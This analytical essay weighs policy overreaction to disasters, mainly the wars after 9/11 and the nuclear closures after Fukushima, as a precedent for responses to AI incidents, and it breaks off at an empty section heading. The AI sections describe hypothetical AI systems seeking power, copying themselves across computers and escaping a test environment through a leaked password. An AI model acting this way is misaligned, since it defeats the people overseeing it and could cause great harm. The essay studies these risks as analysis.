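# Policy overreaction to disasters as a precedent for responses to AI incidents

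## What makes a response worse than the disaster?

A policy overreaction is a response to a disaster or threat that does more harm than it prevents. The usual examples, all disputed, are the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, the closing of nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and governments' emergency measures against Covid-19. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because of the argument that an AI incident could provoke a similar overreaction. In this scenario, an AI system tries to get money, computers or influence that nobody meant it to have, and its operators notice and stop it. The direct damage is limited, perhaps to some stolen funds or a few days of disrupted services. Frightened governments and companies then respond in ways that cause greater losses of life, money or freedom than the system did.

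The argument from precedent combines the claim that responses to disasters have often been worse than the disasters with the claim that people will probably contain an AI incident before it becomes a catastrophe. Either claim could be false. "Worse than the disaster" also has at least two meanings, and a response can be worse in one sense but not in another.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its permitted bounds and nearly causes harm. Power-seeking means an AI system's unintended efforts to gain or keep resources, access or influence. A trading program that makes money for its owner as intended is not seeking power in this sense.

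### Stopping the system, and what it costs

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out in detail how power-seeking AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. His argument rests on six premises about the world by 2070, and he estimates the probability of each as a percentage, assuming the earlier ones hold.

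1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what holding power would let them do (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
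4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with high impact: together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, and he asks readers to treat all of the numbers as tentative. The first figure is probably the most outdated, since he was writing in the year after GPT-3 appeared.

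The argument from precedent applies to AI failures that meet Carlsmith's fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, but not his fifth, the disempowerment of humanity. A trillion dollars is a very large disaster by ordinary standards. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, the Chernobyl accident at about $770 billion and Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. Yet he gives only a 40% chance that damage of that size would grow into disempowerment. On his 2021 figures, a trillion-dollar failure that stops short of disempowerment (about 8%) is therefore more likely than one that does not (about 5%). The six premises leave out smaller incidents. Expecting a contained incident before a catastrophe, or instead of one, is therefore consistent with Carlsmith's argument.

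He uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system's unintended power-seeking and prevent it from getting or keeping the power it seeks. The definition applies however much damage or expense this involves. A correction can be as simple as a laboratory shutting down a system after noticing that it tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), AI companies can already revoke or restrict access to a model that is causing an emergency, and have done so in comparatively minor incidents.

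Correcting an AI system could be especially disruptive if it had broken into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines so many copies that nobody could destroy them all without an extreme "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. That would count as a successful correction, but it would also stop payments, cut off hospital records and halt much of the world's food distribution. It could easily do more damage than the system had done.

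Even a ruinous reset might not be an overreaction if the alternative is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would require great sacrifice or be impossible. Carlsmith allows that people might refuse to accept the damage from a reset and end up sharing power with the system instead, though he thinks things would probably be dire by then.

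The wider reaction can also do harm, after somebody has already dealt with the system itself. Carlsmith expects a high-impact incident to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and a frightening enough one to lead to large-scale bans on certain automated systems. He offers nuclear power as a partial precedent, because accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on it, and he calls those cuts "plausibly net-harmful". This is a brief version of the argument from precedent, but he makes it in brackets, describes it as his impression and gives no estimate to support it. He worries more that warning shots, meaning limited AI incidents that give evidence of a much larger danger, would not provoke a strong enough response.

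### Costs, benefits and opinions

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has tried to make "overreaction" a usable research term rather than a complaint. Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, started from the observation that research on policy failure had no good category for policies that were "too much" or "too soon". Maor's *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* describes a disproportionate response as a lack of "fit" between a policy's costs and benefits, or between its ends and means. An overreaction imposes costs without offsetting benefits, while an underreaction brings a smaller net benefit than some other policy would have.

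Maor's definitions compare an overreaction with doing nothing, but an underreaction with an alternative response. A response that saves many lives at ten times the necessary price has benefits to offset its costs, so it may not count as an overreaction under this wording. Christoph Meyer, of King's College London, defines overreaction more broadly in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (2016). His definition covers governments that act against an exaggerated or illusory threat, and also those that could realistically have met a real one by much cheaper or less risky means.

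Meyer's version is the better guide for an official choosing between options, but it is too loose a test of whether a response was worse than the disaster, since nearly every emergency measure looks wasteful beside a perfect one. For that purpose, an overreaction should be defined more strictly, as a response whose harms and costs exceed the harm it prevents, judged on what people could know at the time. An underreaction is a failure to take measures whose benefits would clearly have exceeded their harms and costs.

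Maor adds that overreaction is both an objective fact and "a matter of interpretation". Maor (2019), in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, allows the costs and benefits to be objective, perceived or both, and sorts policies by what they actually cost and achieve and by what the public thinks of them. Public opinion may not match a policy's effects. A curfew might save lives on balance but strike most people as absurd, or it might achieve nothing and still be popular. Maor gives this mismatch as one reason governments sometimes overreact on purpose.

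Meyer accepts that perceptions are worth studying but insists that they cannot replace an assessment of whether the policy failed. That seems right when the question is how many people a response hurt, but the assessment still involves interpretation, because somebody has to decide which harms to count and how much weight to give them.

### Two tests that can disagree

The net-harm test compares the harm a response does with the further harm it prevents. The phrase "worse than the disaster" suggests a raw comparison instead, between the harm done by the response and the harm done by the disaster. Two invented cases show how much the two comparisons can differ.

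| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the disaster | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths from the response | 3,000 | 500 |
| Further deaths the response prevented | 10,000 | 50 |
| Raw comparison | Fails: 3,000 is more than 1,000 | Passes: 500 is less than 1,000 |
| Net-harm test | Passes: 7,000 fewer deaths on balance | Fails: 450 more deaths on balance |

In the first case, the response killed three times as many people as the disaster, but a government that held back for that reason would have let 7,000 more people die. In the second case, the response killed far fewer people than the disaster, but it killed ten people for every one it saved.

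Let *D* be the harm done by the disaster, *R* the harm done by the response, and *P* the further harm the response prevents. The raw comparison is whether *R* is greater than *D*, and the net-harm test is whether *R* is greater than *P*. *D* is irrelevant to the net-harm test because it is the same under every option. If the disaster has already killed a thousand people, no response can change that, so their deaths cannot favour one option over another.

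*D* can still be evidence about *P*. If a dam bursts and kills 1,000 people, engineers learn something about other dams of the same design, and the case for emptying those reservoirs depends on what they learn. If the cause was a freak event that will not recur, the same death toll does not justify emptying them.

For AI incidents this link between *D* and *P* is especially loose. A company might catch a system misbehaving before it does any damage. On the raw comparison, any response is then worse than the incident, even if it takes only an afternoon of an engineer's time. But the response could prevent no harm, if the behaviour was a harmless quirk, or enormous harm, if the same behaviour would have appeared later in a far more capable system. An argument from precedent that rests on raw comparisons is therefore too broad, because it would count against every precaution that anyone takes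 after a near miss.

People understandably still compare the raw tolls of a disaster and the response to it, because both leave records of deaths and expenses, while prevented deaths leave no records.

### The counterfactual

The net-harm test depends on what would have happened without the response, or with a different one, and nobody can observe that. In the first invented case, the response did more harm than good if it prevented fewer than 3,000 deaths. Two researchers who estimate 10,000 and 2,500 prevented deaths may agree about every recorded death and still disagree about whether the response was a blunder.

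When a response works, it is harder to tell whether it was needed. If engineers close a weak bridge and it never falls, the closure looks unnecessary to anyone who already doubted them. A company that shuts down an AI system cannot see what the system would have done next. Even when a government does nothing, others usually respond. Frightened people change their behaviour, firms withdraw products, and insurers raise their prices. Some of the harm that critics blame on an official measure, and some of the benefit that its defenders claim, would therefore have occurred without it.

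The assessment also depends on which alternative the response is compared with. Suppose that officials in the first case could have prevented the same 10,000 deaths with a measure that killed 300. Their actual response still passes the net-harm test against doing nothing, but it killed 2,700 more people than necessary. Meyer holds that a fair assessment after the event must consider such alternatives. Maor concedes in *Disproportionate policy response* that the proportionate response is a "problematic counterfactual", because researchers must first work out what it would have looked like. He suggests cost-benefit analysis, comparison with expert standards, and surveys of whether people think a policy is proportionate, among other methods. Surveys measure the perceived side of Maor's definition well enough, but they cannot show how much harm the alternative would have done.

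### What people could know

Decision-makers have to act on probabilities. Suppose the 10,000 deaths prevented in the first case were an expected value, based on a one in ten chance that 100,000 people would die without the response. Nine times out of ten, the threat would come to nothing, and the response would kill 3,000 people, save no one and be remembered as an overreaction. It would still be the choice that saves the most lives on average. Likewise, a reckless measure is still a bad decision if it happens to avert a disaster that nobody had grounds to expect.

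Meyer therefore separates failures that people could have avoided at the time from those that become apparent only when somebody adds up the costs and benefits afterwards. He gives the example of swine flu in 2009. The World Health Organization correctly judged how far the virus would probably spread, but did not recognise and communicate early enough that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted. An error of assessment clearly caused the overreaction, but Meyer points out that it is hard to decide whether the error was avoidable.

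Hindsight distorts judgments of underreaction in the same way. Meyer reports that many early warnings of the Rwandan genocide were too vague or too weakly supported to act on, although writers on the genocide have described the warnings as plentiful and of high quality.

This standard is more lenient than hindsight, but it depends on what decision-makers *could* have known, so ignorance does not excuse an official who never asked for the evidence. A measure that was reasonable in the first week, when little was known, can become an overreaction in the tenth if the government keeps it in place after better evidence has arrived, so a verdict on a long response often needs to specify the date it applies to.

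### Wrong size and wrong target

Some responses, large or small, are bad because they are misdirected, meaning that they address something other than what caused the disaster. For example, an AI agent might escape a company's test environment because an engineer left a password in a file, and a parliament might react by banning chatbots in schools. The ban might be wise or foolish on other grounds, but it would do nothing about passwords or test environments.

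Excessive and misdirected responses need different remedies. Scaling back an excessive response helps, but cutting a misdirected one in half only halves its burden and leaves the original danger in place. A misdirected response can be an overreaction and part of an underreaction at once. The country in the example bears the burden of a ban that prevents nothing, while the hole in the test environment stays open. Critics who say only that the government "overreacted" may then get the ban repealed and think the problem is solved.

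Meyer makes a related distinction between the scale of a response, meaning the resources it uses, and its scope. A policy errs in scope when it is counterproductive or moves the danger elsewhere. He also distinguishes errors about the threat from errors about the remedy. A government can misjudge how likely or severe a danger is and then respond sensibly to that mistaken estimate, or it can judge the danger correctly and choose a bad remedy. Either error can misdirect a response. In the invented case, parliament might sincerely believe that school chatbots caused the trouble, or it might know better and ban them anyway.

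### What goes into the count

The invented cases include only deaths, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Real responses also cost money, restrict liberties and cause people to miss out on benefits, and each of these effects is hard to measure even on its own.

Estimates of monetary cost depend heavily on what they include. Meyer gives two estimates, both from 2014, of what the American "war on terror" had cost. The Congressional Research Service, counting US military operations narrowly, reached $1.6 trillion, while an academic project that counted the wider economic cost to the United States reached $4.4 trillion. The comparison figures in Carlsmith's report also measure different things. The $16 trillion for Covid-19 includes a monetary value for deaths and ill health as well as lost output, whereas the $160 billion for Katrina is mostly property damage.

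Forgone benefits are even harder to count, and they matter a great deal for AI. If a government bans a system that would have helped to find a medicine, the patients who go without it will never learn that they were harmed, and researchers cannot identify them. Counting this harm requires a second counterfactual estimate, of what the technology would have achieved. Applying the net-harm test therefore means estimating both the harm the response prevented and part of the harm it caused, since neither can be observed.

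Economists can in principle turn all of this into dollars and add it up. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, writing in *Boston Review*, objects that maximising net utility leaves out rights, duties, equity and dignity, and that analysts are so used to doing it that they hardly notice. His objection is especially strong for emergency measures. Lost wages, for example, don't explain why a year of detention without trial is wrong. A single total also hides who is harmed and who benefits. In the first invented case, the response kills 3,000 people and saves 10,000, but these are probably different people, and the 3,000 may have had no say in the response.

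A response that caused more deaths than it prevented, and also cost money and restricted freedom, did more harm than good however those effects are weighted. If a response saved lives but reduced schooling or free movement, the verdict depends on how much schooling or movement a life is worth, so two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about the response. In such cases it is more informative to report the harms separately and to state how heavily they would have to be weighted for the verdict to change.

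## Did the response to September 11 do more harm than the attacks?

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers from the jihadist group al-Qaeda seized four airliners and killed 2,977 people, most of them at the World Trade Center in New York. Others died later from illnesses linked to dust from the collapsed towers, including 343 New York firefighters by September 2023, the same number of firefighters as died in the attacks. Within a month of the attacks the United States went to war in Afghanistan, whose Taliban government was sheltering al-Qaeda, and in March 2003 it invaded Iraq. It also fought smaller campaigns in many other countries and spent heavily on security at home.

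The response to September 11 did more harm than the attacks in a raw comparison, since the fighting has killed about 300 people for each person who died in the attacks. It is harder to judge whether the response also did more harm than it prevented.

### The toll of the wars

The best-known estimates come from the Costs of War Project, a group of scholars at Brown University. According to the project's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), violence had killed 905,000 to 940,000 people in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen and elsewhere by 2023, including at least 408,749 civilians. Another 3.6 to 3.8 million people had died indirectly, for a total of at least 4.5 million. The project puts the cost to the American government at more than $8 trillion.

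That sum includes more than the cost of fighting. Crawford (2021), in *The U.S. budgetary costs of the post-9/11 wars*, counts about $5.8 trillion that the government had already spent or requested, including money for counterterrorism at home and interest on war borrowing. As of 2021, more than a quarter of the total was still to be paid, mostly for veterans' future medical care and disability payments.

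*Human Cost of Post-9/11 Wars* (Crawford and Lutz, 2021) adds up the direct deaths, meaning deaths from violence, that various original sources report for each war zone. The figures are approximate, but they are based on records of particular deaths.

Nobody has counted the indirect deaths, those from hunger, infectious disease, complications of childbirth and other causes that became more common because war had destroyed livelihoods, hospitals or water supplies. Researchers would normally estimate them as excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, but that is impossible in much of the region. Afghanistan last attempted a census in 1979 and has no working system for registering births and deaths. *How Death Outlives War*, Savell's 2023 study for the project, therefore estimates indirect deaths by multiplying the 905,000 to 940,000 direct deaths by four, which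 gives 3.62 million to 3.76 million.

The multiplier comes from the Geneva Declaration Secretariat (2008), which found three to 15 indirect deaths for each direct one in most conflicts since the early 1990s that had good data. It suggested four as a reasonable average. Savell acknowledges that researchers now doubt any single ratio fits all wars, because poor populations lose far more people to disease than richer ones do. Violence accounted for about 13% of deaths in one region of the Central African Republic and about 67% of war deaths in Bosnia in the 1990s.

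Savell calls four indirect deaths per direct death a conservative average, and expects the true ratio to be lower in Iraq but higher in Afghanistan and Yemen. However, the estimates Savell cites are only about 0.5 for Iraq and 1.5 for Yemen. Both may be too low, but the choice of ratio for Iraq alone can change the total by about a million. If 300,000 people died violently there, a ratio of four implies 1.2 million indirect deaths, and a ratio of 0.5 implies 150,000. The figure of 4.5 million is therefore much less certain than the direct toll, and is best read as a rough indication that indirect deaths probably outnumbered direct ones.

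Neither toll measures how many people would be alive if the United States had responded differently. Savell deliberately does not separate the effects of the wars from those of authoritarian rule, sanctions, drought and earlier conflicts. The direct count includes deaths in Syria from September 2014, three years into its civil war, and deaths in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition did much of the bombing with American support. A critic quoted in Army Times' *Wars in Iraq and Syria cost half a million lives, nearly $3T* (2023) objected to blaming the United States for deaths in the fight against Islamic State and in Iraq's sectarian conflict.

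In judging net harm, whether the deaths would have happened without the response to September 11 matters more than who did the killing. The objection to attributing war deaths to the response is stronger for Syria and Yemen than for Iraq. Militias killed many of the Iraqi dead, but the invasion removed the state that had restrained them.

### Counting the dead in Iraq

Iraq has better data than the other war zones, yet estimates of violent deaths there between March 2003 and August 2007 range from about 100,000 to more than a million. Much of the gap comes from how researchers collected the data.

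Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project founded in 2003, compiles *The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq* mainly from press reports, adding records from morgues, hospitals, charities and the American military. It lists between 187,499 and 211,046 civilians killed, and about 300,000 people including combatants. It misses unreported killings and excludes deaths from disease.

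Household surveys can in principle capture both. Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, sent interviewers to 2,000 households in 100 randomly chosen places to ask about every birth and death since 2001. The interviewers saw death certificates for about three quarters of the deaths. The death rate rose from 2.89 per 1,000 people a year before the invasion to 4.55 after it. Across the whole population, over more than eight years, that increase comes to about 405,000 excess deaths. The researchers added about 56,000 for families who had left the country, which gave 461,000.

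A weakness of the method is that it scales up a small number of deaths. The households reported 383 deaths over the whole period, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 405,000 runs from 48,000 to 751,000. A mistake in one cluster can also change the national estimate substantially. An earlier survey, published in *The Lancet* in 2006, included 24 violent deaths from one cluster even though they occurred outside the study period, and this added about 50,000 to its national estimate.

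Spagat (2024), in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, made the main sources comparable by adding combatant deaths to Iraq Body Count's figures and using the same population numbers for every survey. The results up to mid-2006 were as follows.

| Source | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hagopian and colleagues, household deaths with certificates | 62,000 | 35,000–94,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues, deaths of siblings | 71,000 | 50,000–95,000 |
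| Iraq Body Count, with combatants | 77,000 | none |
| Hagopian and colleagues, all household deaths | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, adjusted | 150,000 | 110,000–230,000 |
| 2006 *Lancet* survey | 670,000 | 440,000–930,000 |

Spagat argues for discarding the *Lancet* survey and two others with very high estimates. An American association of survey researchers censured the *Lancet* survey's lead author for refusing to disclose basic facts about its methods, and another study found evidence of fabricated data. One of the other two, an earlier survey from 2004, covered only 33 clusters, all near a few main roads. The other, a commercial poll that found more than a million deaths, was inconsistent with the same company's other polls in Iraq. The remaining sources agree fairly well, and Iraq Body Count falls near the middle.

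These estimates are not entirely independent of each other. According to *Iraq War mortality estimates*, a 2008 review, the Iraq Family Health Survey could not visit 115 of its 1,086 clusters because of the danger, and its researchers used Iraq Body Count's data to fill the gap. They also raised their estimate by more than 60% to allow for unreported deaths, which Spagat thinks was too much.

Hagopian and colleagues consider press-based counts the least reliable method. They cite a comparison in which Iraq Body Count had recorded fewer than one in four of the deaths in leaked American military logs. This is hard to reconcile with Iraq Body Count's close match to the better surveys, unless the comparison missed many matching records or the surveys also missed many deaths. Surveys do miss some deaths, because no one is left to interview when a whole family has died or fled abroad.

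Spagat puts violent deaths over the first twenty years of the Iraq war at roughly 200,000, including combatants. This conflicts with Iraq Body Count's total of 300,000 and is close to its count of civilians alone. Either figure is compatible with an estimate of 461,000 excess deaths by 2011, which includes non-violent deaths and has a wide uncertainty interval. Violence probably killed a few hundred thousand people in Iraq, and the number who died of other war-related causes is largely unknown.

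### From the attacks to the invasion of Iraq

Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudi and none was Iraqi, and the 9/11 Commission found no operational partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The invasion of Iraq was therefore misdirected as a response to September 11.

Some American conservatives had wanted to remove Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, for years before the attacks. The Project for the New American Century, a think tank founded in 1997, urged President Clinton to do so in an open letter in January 1998. Two of the signatories, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, held the top two posts at the Pentagon on September 11. But until then they belonged to only one of several factions in George W. Bush's government. Colin Powell's State Department was wary of acting without allies, Condoleezza Rice was mainly interested in Russia and China, and Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign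 policy.

The attacks provided no evidence against Iraq, but they seemed to confirm the faction's view that hostile regimes and terrorists were a mortal danger and that America had been too passive. Letters containing anthrax killed five more people that autumn, and officials began to imagine attacks with smallpox or nuclear weapons. The faction already had a plan for Iraq, while nobody had a comparable plan for Saudi Arabia, whose oil the American economy needed.

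According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice-President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

A 1% chance of a nuclear explosion that would kill 500,000 people in a city is an expected loss of 5,000 lives, which justifies a strong response. Treating that chance as a certainty wrongly puts the expected loss at 500,000, which would justify a war expected to kill 100,000 people in order to save 5,000 on average. The rule also cannot be applied consistently, because a war usually carries at least a 1% chance of some catastrophe of its own, and treating that chance as a certainty would rule out the war.

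Suskind's example concerned Pakistan, but the same attitude shaped the case against Iraq. In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

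The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had some basis. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, intelligence agencies had underestimated its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and Saddam had kept inspectors out since 1998, probably in part because he wanted his neighbours to remain unsure what he had. But the American government presented the evidence as much stronger than it was. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding active weapons programmes, and the invasion went ahead before they had finished. Britain's official inquiry into the war concluded in 2016 that military action had not been a last resort at that time, and Costs of War researchers find that American policymakers scarcely considered alternatives. The case for waiting was strong given what people could have known by March 2003, so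 the faulty intelligence only partly excuses the invasion.

The United States would probably not have invaded Iraq in 2003 without the September 11 attacks, because neither Congress nor the public would have supported it. But regime change in Iraq had been official American policy since 1998, and American aircraft were already bombing the country from time to time. The political scientist Frank Harvey argues in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011) that Al Gore, had he won the presidency in 2000, would probably have gone to war too, because he would have faced the same pressures. If Harvey is right, Bush's advisers mattered less than most accounts suggest. Even then, the attacks did not make the war inevitable, because a president still had to choose it and could have fought al-Qaeda in Afghanistan without invading Iraq.

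The Costs of War Project counts about 243,000 direct war deaths in Afghanistan and Pakistan up to 2021, roughly 80 times the toll of the attacks. That figure leaves out Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

### What the wars may have prevented

Defenders of the response point out that al-Qaeda never carried out another attack on that scale in the United States. The war in Afghanistan destroyed the camps where al-Qaeda had trained thousands of recruits, and American forces killed or captured most of the people who had planned the attacks.

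To save as many lives as violence took in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the war there would have had to prevent about 80 attacks as deadly as September 11, or four a year for twenty years. For Iraq, with 300,000 violent deaths, the figure is about 100 attacks. No evidence suggests that al-Qaeda could have carried out nearly that many with hijacked aircraft or conventional bombs. The argument that the wars saved more lives than they took therefore depends on much rarer events, such as a nuclear explosion or an engineered epidemic. It is especially weak for Iraq, because the weapons the country was accused of having did not exist. The wars also created new threats, such as Islamic State, which grew out of an al-Qaeda branch formed in Iraq after the invasion.

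A stronger defence of the Iraq war is that it prevented further harm by Saddam's government. The government killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988, by Human Rights Watch's estimate, and tens of thousands of people after the 1991 uprisings. Human Rights Watch also estimates that up to 290,000 people disappeared under the regime over two decades, which is comparable to the number who died violently after the invasion. Many Iraqi Kurds and Shia Muslims welcomed the regime's fall.

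But most of those killings took place long before 2003. Human Rights Watch argued in 2004 that the war was not a humanitarian intervention, because no mass slaughter was under way or imminent when it began. The mortality surveys partly support this. Hagopian and colleagues compared the war years with January 2001 to February 2003, roughly the last two years of Saddam's rule, so their estimate of excess deaths already accounts for killing at the rate of that period. It does not account for a return to the violence of 1988 or 1991. Saddam might also have faced an uprising in 2011, as Bashar al-Assad did in Syria, and an Iraqi civil war could have killed hundreds of thousands of people without any invasion.

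That possibility makes a firm verdict impossible, but the invasion made civil war nearly certain, when it would otherwise have been only a risk. American officials also made it more likely by dissolving the Iraqi army and dismissing much of the civil service within weeks of taking Baghdad. The Iraq war very probably did more harm than it prevented. The verdict on Afghanistan is less certain, because the threat there was real and the Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. Still, a shorter campaign against al-Qaeda's camps might have achieved most of the benefit with a small part of the harm.

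### What Iraq might mean for AI

Some people who work on AI safety see the invasion of Iraq as a model of how governments might react to an AI disaster that humanity survives. They conclude that a shock can give power to an existing faction whose general outlook it seems to support, even if the faction's proposals have little to do with the event. For example, an AI-assisted terrorist attack might strengthen people who worry mainly about AI systems taking over, even though no system had tried to. That faction could then choose bad policies, or carry out reasonable ones as badly as the United States ran the occupation.

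One view is that elites drove the response, since few Americans were calling for an invasion of Iraq until the government began to argue for one. Others remember much of the public wanting revenge and politicians finding it almost impossible to oppose the war. Both accounts can be true if public anger allowed the government to act but officials chose the target.

A more basic objection is that the United States has fought many wars since 1945, including in Vietnam, Grenada and Panama, so an explanation of the Iraq war should not rest on one unusual shock. Oil may also explain part of the decision to invade. Supporters of the analogy reply that Iraq was different because it was a preventive war and not a response to fresh aggression, though the same could be said of some of the other wars. The objection weakens Iraq as evidence that shocks cause extreme policies. It weakens less the narrower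 claim that the attacks explain the timing of a war that some officials had wanted for years.

The analogy may also fail because September 11 had a hated enemy behind it. People who questioned the Iraq war had to deny that they sympathised with Saddam. An AI accident might be more like the 2018 collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, after which Italians argued about who was to blame but had no foreign enemy to attack. An incident that officials blamed on China would be closer to the case of Iraq.

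A shock would not necessarily favour people who want stricter controls, either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model. The release probably helped opponents of American limits on chip exports by making the limits look futile, although supporters could argue that it made computing power, and therefore the limits, more important.

### Driving instead of flying

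After the attacks, many Americans avoided flying for months, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous over the same distance. This was mostly public behaviour rather than policy, so any resulting deaths are weak evidence about whether governments overreact, though they do show that fear can kill people without any official decision.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the first well-known estimate of extra road deaths after the attacks in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). A dread risk is a rare event that kills many people at once and that people fear more than its average toll warrants. Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He found about 353 extra deaths, more than the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

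A five-year average is a crude baseline because it ignores changes in traffic and road safety, including any in the months just before the attacks. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, also writing in 2004, used the first eight months of 2001 to estimate how many deaths to expect in the last three. They found 1,018 extra deaths, almost three times the estimate based on the five-year average. About 11,000 people died on American roads in that quarter, so the two estimates are about 3% and 9% of the total, small enough to be very sensitive to the choice of baseline.

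In *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of the attacks from time trends, weather and road conditions. They estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, or 981 over three months, close to Sivak and Flannagan's figure. The effect faded, but they thought that as many as 2,300 deaths might be attributable to the attacks. Gigerenzer had extended his comparison to a full year and found about 1,500 extra deaths, a figure he later raised to about 1,600.

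These national totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. In a 2012 regional study, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer found that deaths rose most where driving increased most, as would be expected if the extra driving caused them. Driving rose more in states close to New York, where people were under greater stress, and especially in states with more highway and more cars per inhabitant. This supports the explanation, but it is still a correlation between regions. Jenny Su and colleagues had proposed another cause in 2009, after finding that deaths rose in the north-east without an unexpected rise in miles driven, while more of the drivers in fatal crashes there were cited for alcohol or drugs. Stress may have made people drive less safely, in addition to making them drive more.

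If the annual estimates are right, the extra road deaths equalled between half and three quarters of the deaths in the attacks. Avoiding planes prevented almost no deaths, since no hijacking followed, so in hindsight that choice fails the net-harm test. Travellers in October 2001 could not have known that no hijacking would follow, although they could have known that driving was dangerous.

Airport security policy probably caused more road deaths later. In a separate study published in 2007, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon found that the screening of all checked baggage, introduced by the end of 2002, reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. They estimated that people driving to avoid the inconvenience led to about 130 extra road deaths in three months.

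### Was security at home worth the money?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have made the most thorough cost-benefit analysis of American homeland security. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they estimate that increases in domestic security spending totaled more than $1 trillion over the decade after the attacks, with the annual increase reaching about $75 billion by the end. Since nobody knows how many attacks the spending prevented, they calculated how many it would have had to prevent to pay for itself.

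Let *C* be the yearly cost of the extra security, *L* the loss from a successful attack, and *r* the share of attacks that the extra security stops. The spending breaks even if at least *C* / (*L* × *r*) attacks would otherwise succeed each year. Mueller and Stewart assumed that earlier measures stopped half of all attacks and that the new ones stopped a further 45%, which they regarded as generous. They put the loss from a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 at $100 million. On those figures, the spending would break even only if at least 1,667 such attacks would otherwise succeed each year, or more than four a day.

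The answer depends heavily on the size of the attack:

| Loss per attack | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 |
| $5 billion | 33 |
| $200 billion, a high estimate for September 11 | 0.8, or one every 14 months |
| $5 trillion | 0.03, or one every 30 years |

Defenders of the spending reply that attacks were rare because security was tight. Mueller and Stewart's method already accounts for this, because it is based on the attacks that would have occurred without the spending, not the few that did occur. To think the money was well spent, someone has to believe that terrorists would otherwise have mounted dozens of attacks a year costing $5 billion each, or one like September 11 nearly every year. In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), Mueller and Stewart reviewed 50 cases of Islamist plots against the United States since 2001 and found most of the plotters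 incompetent. But the authorities had uncovered these plots, and more capable people may have given up because the defences looked too strong.

The spending is easier to defend as protection against nuclear attack, the last row of the table. A nuclear attack on a large city could cost trillions of dollars, and preventing one every thirty years would justify all the spending, but only if the spending would stop 45% of nuclear attacks. Passenger screening and guards at public buildings would do little against a bomb in a shipping container, so the argument supports port inspections and the protection of nuclear material much more than it supports the budget as a whole.

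Others object that Mueller and Stewart count too little of the damage, because an attack also spreads fear and may provoke a ruinous war. If another September 11 would lead to another $8 trillion of spending, preventing it is worth far more than $200 billion. This forecast may well be right, but using it to justify one costly reaction assumes that the government cannot avoid another. Learning to react more calmly would save as much for far less money.

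Judging the response as a whole also obscures large differences between individual measures. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, well within what American regulators normally accept, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million per life saved. The doors addressed the weakness that the hijackers had used.

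## Did closing nuclear plants after Fukushima kill more people than the accident?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The water knocked out the emergency generators, the cooling systems stopped, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Within 14 months every reactor in Japan had stopped. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023.

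The closures probably killed more people than radiation from the accident ever will. It is less clear whether they killed more than the accident as a whole, because most deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a response. The German closures were very probably an overreaction, judged by the harm they prevented. Japan had good reasons to stop its reactors at first, but weaker reasons to keep most of them off for so long.

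### Four separate death tolls

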